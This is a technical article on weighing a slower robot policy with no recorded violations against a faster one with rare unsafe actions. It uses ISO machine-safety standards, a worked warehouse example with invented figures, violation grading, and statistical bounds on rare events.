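# Choosing Between a Slower Robot Policy with No Recorded Violations and a Faster One with Rare Unsafe Actions

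## The decision, its terms and a worked example

A robot policy is the trained controller that selects the robot's next action from its sensor data. It is usually a neural network that takes in camera images, distance readings and joint positions many times a second and outputs motor commands. Teams usually train more than one policy, changing settings between runs, then test them side by side and choose one to release.

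Suppose a team must choose between two policies for a robot that works near people. The slow policy broke no safety limit in testing. The fast policy got more work done but acted unsafely on a few occasions. The team can deploy the slow policy, deploy the fast policy, deploy the fast policy under restrictions, or hold both back and keep testing. A wrong choice can reduce the customer's output or expose workers on the floor to a risk of injury.

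### Who has to choose

For decades this choice rarely arose with industrial robots, because most of them worked behind fences and followed fixed programs. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* calls such machines "deterministic", since fixed rules produce a constant result, and calls humanoids that run on artificial intelligence "probabilistic". Testing a probabilistic machine covers only a sample of its behaviour, so it can miss rare unsafe actions.

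Robot makers are also starting to remove the barriers between robots and people. Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, has humanoids working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, but it designed its next model, the 129 kg Digit 5, to share the floor with people. When someone gets too close, a separate safety controller will make the robot move around them, stop or sit down, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Fleets may also soon be large enough for rare faults to matter. The logistics company GXO and the humanoid maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

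The choice has commercial consequences for robot makers. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, argues in Alliancy's *Robots humanoïdes* that a deployed robot needs enough uptime and a fast enough pace to earn back the customer's investment. Cobot's chief executive told Mint that the company, which builds wheeled robots with arms for hospitals and factories, has settled for walking speed and a modest grip.

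Integrators, the firms that fit robots into a customer's factory or warehouse, face the same tension between safety and performance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of robots that work alongside people. This is the integrators' opinion, not a measurement of how much performance is lost. A self-driving company faces a similar problem when one software version waits a long time at junctions and another merges sooner but occasionally cuts in too close.

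### The terms

*Reward* is the score a policy earns in training for getting the task done. A warehouse robot might earn a point for each item picked and a fraction of a point for each metre of progress towards the shelf. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.

A *constraint* is a stated limit on behaviour that the team keeps separate from the reward. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) lists avoiding collisions and staying within the robot's joint limits as typical examples. A *violation* is one recorded breach of a constraint, whether or not anyone was hurt. If an arm swings past a worker's shoulder faster than a constraint allows, the recorded breach is a violation even if the worker never notices.

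*Safety cost* is the number a training algorithm adds up when the policy breaches constraints. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes a standard set of simulated walking robots for which part of the reward equals the robot's velocity. The safety cost goes up by 1 whenever the velocity exceeds a threshold, so going faster earns more reward but, above the threshold, also adds safety cost. The limit on the total is 25 per episode, which means a policy described as "trained with safety constraints" can meet its training target while breaking the speed limit 25 times in a single run.

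The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to subtracting a penalty from the reward to keep a single number, because a violation may be rare but catastrophic. An average over thousands of good hours can hide it.

The next few terms come from machine safety. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic international standard on machine risk, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Severity* is how bad the injury would be if a violation led to harm. It can differ between violations of the same size. A gripper that exceeds its speed limit by a given margin could brush a sleeve or pin a hand against a steel shelf.

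*Exposure* means the hours or miles of operation over which violations can occur. One robot working for 4,000 hours has the same exposure as four robots working for 1,000 hours each. Machine-safety engineers use the word slightly differently, to mean the presence of people near the hazard. *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (Warren Forensics, 2022) lists exposure in this second sense as one of three factors that determine the probability of harm under the ISO standard, along with the chance that a hazardous event happens and the chance that the person can avoid it. All three vary across a warehouse. An arm moving too fast in an empty aisle endangers nobody, and a worker who sees the arm coming is more likely to avoid it than one whose back is turned.

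*Residual risk* is the risk left after all protective measures are in place. ISO distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user adds training, supervision and working procedures. If a laser scanner stops the robot arm whenever someone walks up, but cannot detect a hand reaching through from the far side of the shelf, the risk of the arm hitting that hand is part of the residual risk.

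One more term needs some arithmetic. The *protective separation distance* is the gap a robot must keep so that it can stop before a person reaches it. Bajrami and colleagues give the following condition for a robot cell with a laser scanner:

R ≥ v·t + h·(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

Here R is the distance, v the robot's speed, t the reaction time of the safety system, h the person's walking speed (1.6 m/s by convention), a the robot's braking deceleration, and C an allowance for measurement error and for the part of a body that gets past the scanner undetected. The robot travels v·t before braking starts and v²/(2a) while braking, and the person keeps walking throughout. With an illustrative reaction time of 0.2 s, deceleration of 2 m/s² and allowance of 0.2 m, the robot needs a gap of 1.77 m at 1 m/s and 2.58 m at 1.5 m/s. A narrow aisle may not have room for the extra 0.8 m, in which case the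 robot has to slow down.

### Why training produces such pairs

Speed earns reward, and caution around people takes time. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, estimated how much time on a real production line, where their employer, the robot maker Neuromeka, had put a two-armed robot to work soldering motor cables without a fence. The robot dropped to 70% of normal speed when someone came near and stopped when someone came nearer still. The team replayed sensor recordings from the production of ten motors and compared the result with a robot that never reacted to anyone. Slowing and stopping added about 9% to production time. A more conventional rule, an immediate stop whenever the sensor picked up anything within 0.2 m of the table, added 23%. Ten motors make a small sample, but it is hardly surprising that caution adds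 time, and the gap between 9% and 23% suggests that the amount depends a good deal on how the robot is careful.

During training, the reward determines how heavily a policy is penalized for delays and unsafe actions. In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) trained a service robot to cross a room full of simulated pedestrians. The robot earned 50 points for reaching its goal and lost 50 for hitting a pedestrian or running out of time, with smaller rewards for progress and forward motion along the way. A robot that waited until time ran out therefore received the same final penalty as one that hit somebody. The resulting policy ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of episodes and collided with a pedestrian in 17.4% of them when the room held ten. *TASC* gives these incentives as the most plausible cause of both figures, together with simulated pedestrians who would walk into a robot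 even when it had stopped.

The same team also produced a pair of policies with this trade-off between speed and safety, more or less by accident, by changing one training setting. They trained another policy with the same code and reward, but always with seven pedestrians in the room instead of a random number up to ten. It took about a second longer per trip than the original, which needed nine to ten seconds, and hit pedestrians less often at every crowd size tested. With ten people, it hit pedestrians in 15.4% of episodes, against 17.4% for the original. However, it hit the walls more often in the smaller crowds, so it was not safer in every respect. Malmir and colleagues trained this variant only once and call the comparison indicative.

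Making a policy safer can severely reduce its performance. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a common training algorithm on 18 simulated robot tasks, once without a safety penalty and once with a penalty that adjusted itself to keep unsafe behaviour under a limit. The penalised version cut violations beyond the limit to 2.6% of the unpenalised version's level, but earned only 24% of its reward. The researchers also explain that no formula gives the right penalty in advance. If the penalty is too small, the policy behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing. Teams therefore try several values and end up with several policies, some faster and some more careful.

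Later work has found similar losses and some ways to limit them. On one simulated task in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), two training methods each cut safety cost by 91% but kept only 14% and 20% of the reward. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), a method that estimates whether the robot is heading toward a violation reduced violations substantially and kept returns competitive, especially in navigation. Without its safety component, the method earned high returns but mostly violated the constraints badly. How much speed a team must give up for safety evidently depends on how well it trains the policy. These results come from simulations with abstract hazards, so the percentages do not apply to a warehouse.

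### A worked example

This example uses a fictional company and invented figures. The company runs mobile robots, each a wheeled base with an arm, that pick stock from shelves in aisles they share with workers. *Locus Robotics launches Locus Array for fully autonomous fulfillment* (Demaitre, 2026) describes a real robot of this kind, with a base that can move in any direction, a vision system and a picking arm. The company has trained a slow policy and a fast policy and tested each for 1,000 hours. In its records, a violation means the robot moved above the permitted speed while a person was inside the protective separation distance.

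| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Slow policy, output | 50 picks an hour |
| Slow policy, test record | 0 violations in 1,000 hours |
| Fast policy, output | 60 picks an hour |
| Fast policy, test record | 4 violations in 1,000 hours |
| Fleet | 100 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year |
| Exposed workers | 400 |
| Violations that cause a serious injury | 1 in 2,000 |
| Serious injuries that are fatal | 1 in 20 |
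| Value of one pick | $0.10 |
| Value set on one serious injury, deaths included | $1.5 million |

The output figures are modest. Automated Warehouse's *Brightpick launches Autopicker 2.0 with in-motion picking, upgraded AI* reports that Brightpick, which makes a mobile picking robot, claims an average of 70 to 80 picks an hour and says this matches a typical warehouse worker. That is a vendor's number for a different machine, but it makes 50 and 60 believable.

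The fleet's exposure is 100 × 4,000 = 400,000 hours a year. If the company deploys the fast policy everywhere and it behaves as it did in the test, the yearly totals are:

- Extra picks: 10 an hour × 400,000 hours = 4 million.
- Value of the extra picks: 4 million × $0.10 = $400,000.
- Violations: 4 per 1,000 hours × 400,000 hours = 1,600.
- Serious injuries: 1,600 ÷ 2,000 = 0.8.

Together, 100 robots complete 1,000 hours of work in ten hours. At the test rate of four violations per 1,000 hours, the company should therefore expect about four violations every ten hours, which is little more than a working shift. Over a year, the expected number of serious injuries is between 0.5 and 1.

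These totals are less certain than they look. The 1,600 is extrapolated from four events, and the slow policy's true violation rate may be above zero even though it had no recorded violations. The figure of one serious injury per 2,000 violations must come from outside the test, because four violations are too few to estimate it. The $400,000 is the gain over this particular slow policy, which may be slower than necessary.

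Before comparing the policies, the company grades the violations by the harm they could have caused, since four slight breaches at the edge of the protective distance are much less serious than four at arm's length. Next it estimates how often each policy acts unsafely, allowing for the uncertainty of an estimate based on 1,000 hours. It then works out how much it loses by running the slow policy and whether that policy has to be slow. It chooses a decision rule only after it has assessed the harm, the rates and the loss. It checks the result against the law and the safety standards, which may forbid the policy that the rule favors, and considers whether a restricted version of the fast policy would keep most of the extra picks. Finally it takes the case to a release review, the formal process in which the company approves, limits or refuses the deployment and sets the conditions under which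 it will withdraw the robots.

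## Grade violations by the harm they could cause

A count of violations does not measure risk, because it weights every violation equally. Driving slightly too fast two metres from a worker counts as one violation, and so does hitting a worker in the face with a gripper. The fast policy's four violations in 1,000 hours could be harmless speeding or four incidents that nearly fractured someone's skull. The company has to use the log to work out what injury each violation could have caused.

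### Analysing a hazard

The method comes from ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk whose definitions of harm and risk appear above. ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, used to contain its own version of the steps. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared its 2011 and 2025 editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They found that the 2025 edition leaves the method to ISO 12100 and lists what the analysis has to cover, including 22 kinds of task, up from 10, ranging from commissioning to disposal. The analysis has to go beyond normal operation because a technician who changes the robot's software may stand much closer to the arm than any picker does.

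The analyst starts with the limits of use: which aisles the robots work in, how fast they can move and who else is there. The analyst then lists the hazards, meaning anything that could injure someone. One hazard in the example is the gripper reaching into a shelf, where it can crush a hand against the steel frame.

The analyst then estimates how likely that injury is. This depends on how often workers have a hand on the same shelf as the gripper (called exposure in machine safety), how often the policy moves the gripper too fast while a hand is there, and whether the worker can pull the hand away. A gripper moving at 0.8 m/s covers 0.3 m in less than 0.4 seconds, so the worker has very little time to react. The analyst combines this likelihood with the severity of the injury, perhaps several broken fingers, to estimate the risk. If the risk is too high, the company adds a protective measure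 and repeats the analysis, since the measure may create a new hazard.

The four violations hurt nobody, so the analyst has to grade them by the harm they could have caused. A sensible convention is to grade each violation by the worst injury that some ordinary difference could have produced, such as the worker standing half a step closer. If the analyst used the worst conceivable injury instead, nearly every violation by a heavy machine would count as fatal and the grades would be useless.

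### How much room a moving robot needs

A robot's speed affects both the chance of a collision and the harm it does. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people, has a separate rule for each.

The rule for avoiding collisions is called speed and separation monitoring. It requires the robot to keep the protective separation distance at all times. According to the specification's definition, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes, the distance runs from "any moving hazardous part" of the robot to any person in the shared space. The full formula splits the single allowance in the earlier condition into three parts:

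S = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S is the distance, v_h is the person's walking speed (1.6 m/s if the system does not measure it) and v_r is the robot's speed. T_r is the reaction time, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop and S_s is its braking distance. The allowance consists of C, Z_d and Z_r. C is the intrusion distance, which is how far part of a body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the person's and the robot's positions.

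With the same illustrative robot as before (0.2 s reaction time, 2 m/s² deceleration, 0.2 m total allowance), the distances are:

| Part of the distance | At 0.5 m/s | At 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.72 m | 1.52 m |
| Robot moving before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot moving while it brakes | 0.06 m | 0.56 m |
| Allowance for intrusion and position errors | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
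| Protective separation distance | 1.08 m | 2.58 m |

Tripling the speed makes the braking distance nine times as long. The largest part at either speed is still the distance the person walks.

Published distances vary widely. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small tabletop arm moving at 0.5 m/s. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 m for a larger arm moving at 5 m/s, but leaves out the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position. The second figure looks too low because it assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and 50 mm, while an arm braking steadily from 5 m/s over 0.1 seconds travels 250 mm. A company should measure its own robot's stopping time and distance with the heaviest load it will carry.

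Engineers can also solve the formula for speed and use the result as a limit, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. The example robot may move at up to 1.15 m/s when the nearest person is 2 m away and 0.43 m/s at 1 m. Within 0.52 m it must stand still, because the person could cover 0.32 m before the robot began to brake and the allowance makes up the rest. Better sensing shortens these distances. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes systems that track a person's body continuously and calculate everywhere the person and the robot could be next. These systems can keep a robot working when someone is about 0.2 m away.

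### What happens on contact

The other rule, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people but restricts its speed so that the contact does not hurt. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the speed limit from a simple collision model. A robot of mass m_R moves at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H, and the soft tissue between them acts as a spring with stiffness k. The spring compresses until the robot and body part are moving at the same speed, which is when the force on the tissue is greatest.

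By then the two masses have lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H). The spring has taken up that energy, which equals F²/(2k) for a peak force F. Setting the two expressions equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within a permitted value F:

v = F / √(μk)

Both masses are effective masses, the share of the robot or the body that takes part in the impact. ISO/TS 15066 calculates the robot's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. If the example robot's arm has 16 kg of moving parts and carries 2 kg, including the gripper, its effective mass is 2 + 8 = 10 kg. Zanella and colleagues point out that this formula usually overestimates the effective mass, which makes the speed limit stricter than necessary, but underestimates it in some arm positions.

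Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for the human body. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm (75,000 N/m) and a permitted force of 140 N. The specification doubles the permitted force for a brief impact, except on the skull and face. For a free hand the calculation is therefore:

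- Combined mass: μ = (10 × 0.6) ÷ 10.6 = 0.566 kg.
- Permitted force: 2 × 140 = 280 N.
- Permitted speed: 280 ÷ √(0.566 × 75,000) = 1.36 m/s.

If the hand is up against a shelf, the permitted speed drops to about an eighth of the speed for a free hand. Engineers call this kind of contact clamping, or quasi-static contact, as opposed to a free impact, in which the body part can recoil. Because a clamped hand cannot recoil, it behaves as if it had infinite mass, and μ becomes the robot's full 10 kg. The permitted force is also no longer doubled, so the permitted speed is 140 ÷ √(10 × 75,000) = 0.16 m/s.

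| Body region | Permitted force when clamped | Stiffness | Effective mass | Permitted speed, free impact | Permitted speed, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.24 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

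The specification may be too lenient about clamping. According to Zanella and colleagues, it uses the lower force limit for a clamped body part but still calculates the mass as though the body part could recoil. That would allow 0.68 m/s for the example's clamped hand, more than four times the speed in the table. Their criticism seems right for a hand against a steel shelf. The specification does account for the lack of recoil in the legs, where it sets the effective mass at 75 kg because a standing person cannot pull a leg away.

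Even the stricter formula counts only the energy the robot has at the moment of contact. If the motors keep pushing, the force on a clamped hand continues to rise. A moving base also increases the potential harm. If the whole machine weighs 200 kg and rolls into a hand against a shelf, the formula permits a speed of less than 0.04 m/s.

Harm also depends on contact area. ISO/TS 15066 limits pressure as well as force, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the pressure limit is usually reached first with sharp edges and the force limit with broad or padded surfaces. Take an illustrative pressure limit of 200 N/cm² and a gripper edge that touches 0.3 cm² of skin. The edge may then press with at most 60 N, and the permitted speed for a clamped hand drops from 0.16 to 0.07 m/s. Two policies that move the arm in the same way can therefore do different amounts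 of harm if one more often puts the gripper's edge first.

All these limits are set where pain begins, well before serious injury. They draw partly on a University of Mainz study of 100 healthy adults, which measured how much force and pressure people could take at 29 places on the body before feeling pain. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the specification's limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature. They tested 112 people to obtain better limits. Han and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, provide some support for doubling the limits for brief impacts. They report that people typically tolerate about twice as much force in an impact as in pinching before they feel pain, though their own trial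 covered only two places on the body.

A robot often cannot tell which part of a person it might hit. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (2025) notes that companies typically set one constant speed to suit the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace. If the face is within reach, the example's arm would have to stay at or below 0.14 m/s, even with no risk of clamping. This is too slow for picking, so the company relies on separation distance instead. Hartmann and colleagues likewise expect separation monitoring or physical barriers to remain the better choice for faster work. The 2025 standard also requires a reduced-speed function capped at 0.25 m/s, but even at that speed the example's arm would exceed the limit for a face or a clamped hand.

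### Grading the four violations

The company's engineers go through the test log and find the following. The permitted speeds come from the separation formula.

| Violation | Speed and distance | Permitted speed | Worst plausible injury | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base drives towards a worker who is watching it | 1.5 m/s at 2.0 m | 1.15 m/s | Bruise | Slight |
| Arm swings behind a worker's back | 0.9 m/s at 1.0 m | 0.43 m/s | Painful blow to the shoulder | Slight |
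| Gripper reaches towards a shelf where a worker has a hand | 0.8 m/s at 0.3 m | 0 | Crushed fingers | Serious |
| Arm crosses at head height as a worker stands up | 1.2 m/s at 0.4 m | 0 | Facial fracture or eye injury | Serious |

The driving base needed 0.86 m to stop, so it would have stopped more than a metre short of a worker who stood still. A worker who can see the robot is unlikely to walk straight towards it without slowing down, but even then the robot would have braked to about 0.4 m/s by the time they met. The arm behind the worker's back was moving only slightly faster than the contact model's 0.79 m/s limit for a free impact on the shoulder, so it could have caused pain but probably not much more.

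The gripper near the hand was moving at five times the permitted speed for a clamped hand. The arm at head height was moving at almost nine times the permitted speed for the face. In the model, peak force rises in proportion to speed, so it would reach about 570 N, against a limit of 65 N. Tissue no longer behaves like a simple spring at such forces, so 570 N is not a reliable prediction, but it is enough to place the violation in the serious grade.

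The grades change what the company should try to fix. In the example, 1 violation in 2,000 causes a serious injury. If only violations graded serious can cause such injuries, and they make up half of all violations, then 1 in 1,000 of them does. The fleet's 1,600 violations a year would include 800 serious ones, which would account for all of the expected 0.8 serious injuries. Retraining the policy to eliminate either grade would halve the number of violations, but eliminating the slight ones would prevent none of those injuries, while eliminating the serious ones would prevent nearly all of them. The 50:50 split comes from just four events, so the company cannot rely heavily on it yet.

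### Using near misses as evidence

All four violations were near misses. Nobody was hurt, but somebody might have been in slightly different circumstances. The company has to rely on near misses because serious injuries are too rare to appear in testing. At four violations per 1,000 hours and an average of one serious injury per 2,000 violations, it would take 500,000 hours to expect one serious injury, which is more than a year's work for the entire fleet.

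A near miss is useful only if the log records the robot's speed and direction, the distance to the nearest part of the person's body, what was behind the person, and what ended the event, which is easy to overlook. If a laser scanner stopped the arm, the engineers should ask how often the scanner might fail. If the worker happened to step back, only luck prevented contact. The engineers can also replay the event in simulation with the worker half a step closer or half a second later, and see how often the arm makes contact and at what speed. Two violations with the same recorded distance may give very different results.

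Near misses are weaker evidence of how often injuries will happen. The ratio of near misses to injuries differs between hazards, so a ratio from forklifts or fenced robots may not apply to a mobile picking arm. Workers may also be more careful around a robot on trial than around one they have worked beside for a year.

The absence of serious injuries is not reassuring while people have had little exposure to these robots. Humanoid makers told Mint they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. The same article mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Such events matter more as humanoids get heavier, because the same movement by a robot several times heavier could do far more damage.

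### How a safety cost can hide severe events

The training algorithm may not use these grades. A safety cost like the one described earlier, which adds 1 each time a check finds a speed breach, ignores how close anyone is. Suppose the checks run 20 times a second. If the base drives too fast for three seconds with no one nearby, the safety cost rises by 60. If the arm crosses at head height in a fifth of a second, it rises by 4. The algorithm would then treat the harmless event as 15 times worse than the dangerous one, and it could lower the total by producing fewer long, distant breaches and more short, close ones.

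A similar problem can arise in simulations that end the run after a collision, because the safety cost stops accumulating. A policy that hits somebody early may finish with a lower total than one that passes ten people slightly too fast.

The company can base the safety cost on potential harm, for instance by dividing the robot's speed by the permitted contact speed for the nearest body part. The arm behind the worker's back would then add about 1.1, the gripper near the hand 5 and the arm at head height 9. But eight or nine minor blows to the shoulder would still count as much as one blow to the face, so the company should give serious violations a separate constraint with a limit of zero. It should also report them separately in the test results, because a single total can hide them there too.

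Some researchers limit the robot's energy instead. Zanella and colleagues describe a controller with an energy budget that a learning algorithm can work within during and after training. An energy limit is useful because energy is a physical quantity, but it doesn't account for contact area. Zanella and colleagues give the example that the same energy causes sharp pain when delivered by a needle but little or none when delivered by a foam ball.

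### What ISO 10218:2025 covers

Most of ISO/TS 15066 is now part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for those that install them. Hartmann and colleagues report that the formulas for separation distance became a binding annex of Part 2. The force and pressure limits for 29 body regions and the method for measuring them became "informative" annexes, meaning guidance, although the main text refers to the limits and requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures. Part 2 also has a new requirement to assess contact with the head and face separately. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, Part 1 now includes safety requirements for robots intended to work alongside people and a test of the maximum force that the weakest class of robots can exert.

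The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, since the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade. The company therefore has to assess the picking robot's arm and gripper together with the goods and shelves.

ISO (2025) excludes places that the public or non-working adults can enter, along with medical and household robots and service robots that the public can approach. The exclusion makes sense given where the limits come from, because a force that a healthy adult barely notices might injure a small child or a frail person. If the company let customers walk through its aisles, it could no longer use ISO 10218 to justify the robots' speed.

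Part 2 also leaves out some of the picking robot's hazards, even when only workers are present. It covers an arm on a mobile platform, including the gripper near a worker's hand, but not hazards from the platform's movement, such as when the base drives down the aisle. ISO has a working draft of a separate standard for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1.

### Robots that can fall over

Stopping a wheeled robot usually removes the danger, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. If a safety system cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person the system was meant to protect. It "can fall over and crush you", Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told Mint.

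A falling humanoid could hit a person with far more energy than the picking robot's arm. Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a humanoid that weighs 176 pounds, or about 80 kg. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, it releases roughly 700 joules when it falls over. The arm, with an effective mass of 10 kg, has about 11 joules at 1.5 m/s. A person in the way would not absorb all 700 joules, but even a tenth of that would be about six times the arm's energy.

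A humanoid running a slow policy could stay within every speed limit and still fall over beside someone, so the company would have to log falls, stumbles and power cuts with a person within falling distance and count them as violations. It would also have to distinguish stops in which the robot keeps its balance from those in which it loses power.

Manufacturers are trying different solutions. Neura's founder told Mint that its robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses in on itself instead of toppling. Dexmate, a Californian company, avoids legs and puts the battery and electronics in a low wheeled base.

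No ISO standard yet covers these hazards in industry. According to the proposal for one, published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told ZDNet Korea that the more than 120 experts on the project, from 17 countries, aimed to publish the standard in about May 2028.

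ISO lists the document as a committee draft, so its requirements may still change. It covers the robots themselves and applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover installing them in a particular workplace.

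## Estimate how often each policy acts unsafely

The number of violations in a 1,000-hour test depends a lot on chance, so the company needs a range of plausible violation rates for each policy before it compares the two.

### Zero events and four events

Suppose the slow policy commits violations independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT), which shrinks as the rate rises. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

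e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For T = 1,000 hours, the limit is 3 violations per 1,000 hours, which is not far below the 4 recorded for the fast policy.

The lower end of the fast policy's range is the rate at which four or more violations would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving the Poisson formula for both gives an exact interval of 1.1 to 10.2 violations per 1,000 hours. A common shortcut, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, gives 0.1 to 7.9, which understates the upper end. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, suggests using the exact interval when there are fewer than 30 events.

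| | Slow policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in 1,000 hours | 0 | 4 |
| 95% range per 1,000 hours | 0 to 3.0 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| Fleet violations a year | 0 to 1,200 | 440 to 4,100 |
| Serious injuries a year, at 1 per 2,000 violations | 0 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 2.0 |

The slow policy's 95% range puts the full 5% error probability above its upper limit, because a rate cannot be negative. If it put 2.5% there, as the fast policy's range does, the upper limit would be 3.7 per 1,000 hours. The bottom row probably overstates the slow policy's injuries, because a slower robot tends to do less harm per violation. The range for the fast policy's two serious violations alone is 0.24 to 7.2 per 1,000 hours, a factor of 30.

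The ranges in the table overlap, but overlap is a crude way to compare two policies. A more direct way is to calculate how likely this record would be if their true rates were equal. Both policies ran for 1,000 hours, so each violation would be as likely to come from one as from the other, and the probability that all four would come from the fast policy is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 6.25%. Researchers usually require a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, so this record is not enough to show that their rates differ. If the company had no view beforehand about which policy was worse, it should also count the chance that all four would come from the slow policy, which doubles the figure to 12.5%.

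The fast policy is still more likely to be the less safe of the two, and its speed was a reason to expect this before anyone tested it. A fifth violation by the fast policy, with none by the slow one, would have lowered the probability to 1/32, or 3.1%. If the fast policy's true rate is 4 violations per 1,000 hours and the slow policy's is zero, a new test of about 1,700 hours for each policy has an 80% chance of producing at least five violations.

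### How many hours a low rate takes to prove

Suppose the company wants to claim that the slow policy commits fewer than 1 violation per 100,000 hours, or four a year across the fleet. Setting 3/T equal to 1/100,000 gives T = 300,000 hours without a violation. Ten test robots working 4,000 hours a year each would need seven and a half years. A single violation during testing would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

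Claims about injuries take far longer to confirm. In the example, the fast policy would cause 0.04 deaths a year, or one per 10 million hours. To confirm that rate by counting deaths, the whole fleet would have to work for 75 years, or 30 million hours, without one.

Engineers first met this problem in aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

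Butler and Finelli also looked at whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the wait. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolates it. They fitted such curves to six programs from an earlier experiment. For one program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the 23rd would take 340,000 years to appear. Even with testing at 1,000 times real speed, the last necessary bug in a system that receives one input a minute would still take between 19 and 66 years to find, depending on the program.

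In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why the returns diminish. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, so the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Their other result is easier to apply to the slow policy. An observer who initially knows nothing about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure should assign a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a violation, the chance of 1,000 more is one half. The chance that the fleet operates for a year, or 400,000 hours, without a violation is 1,000 / 401,000, or about 0.25%.

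For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock calculated the necessary mileage at 95% confidence, using American human drivers as the benchmark:

| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
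| Rate 20% below human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. These are minimums, because they were calculated as if the death rate for human drivers were known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

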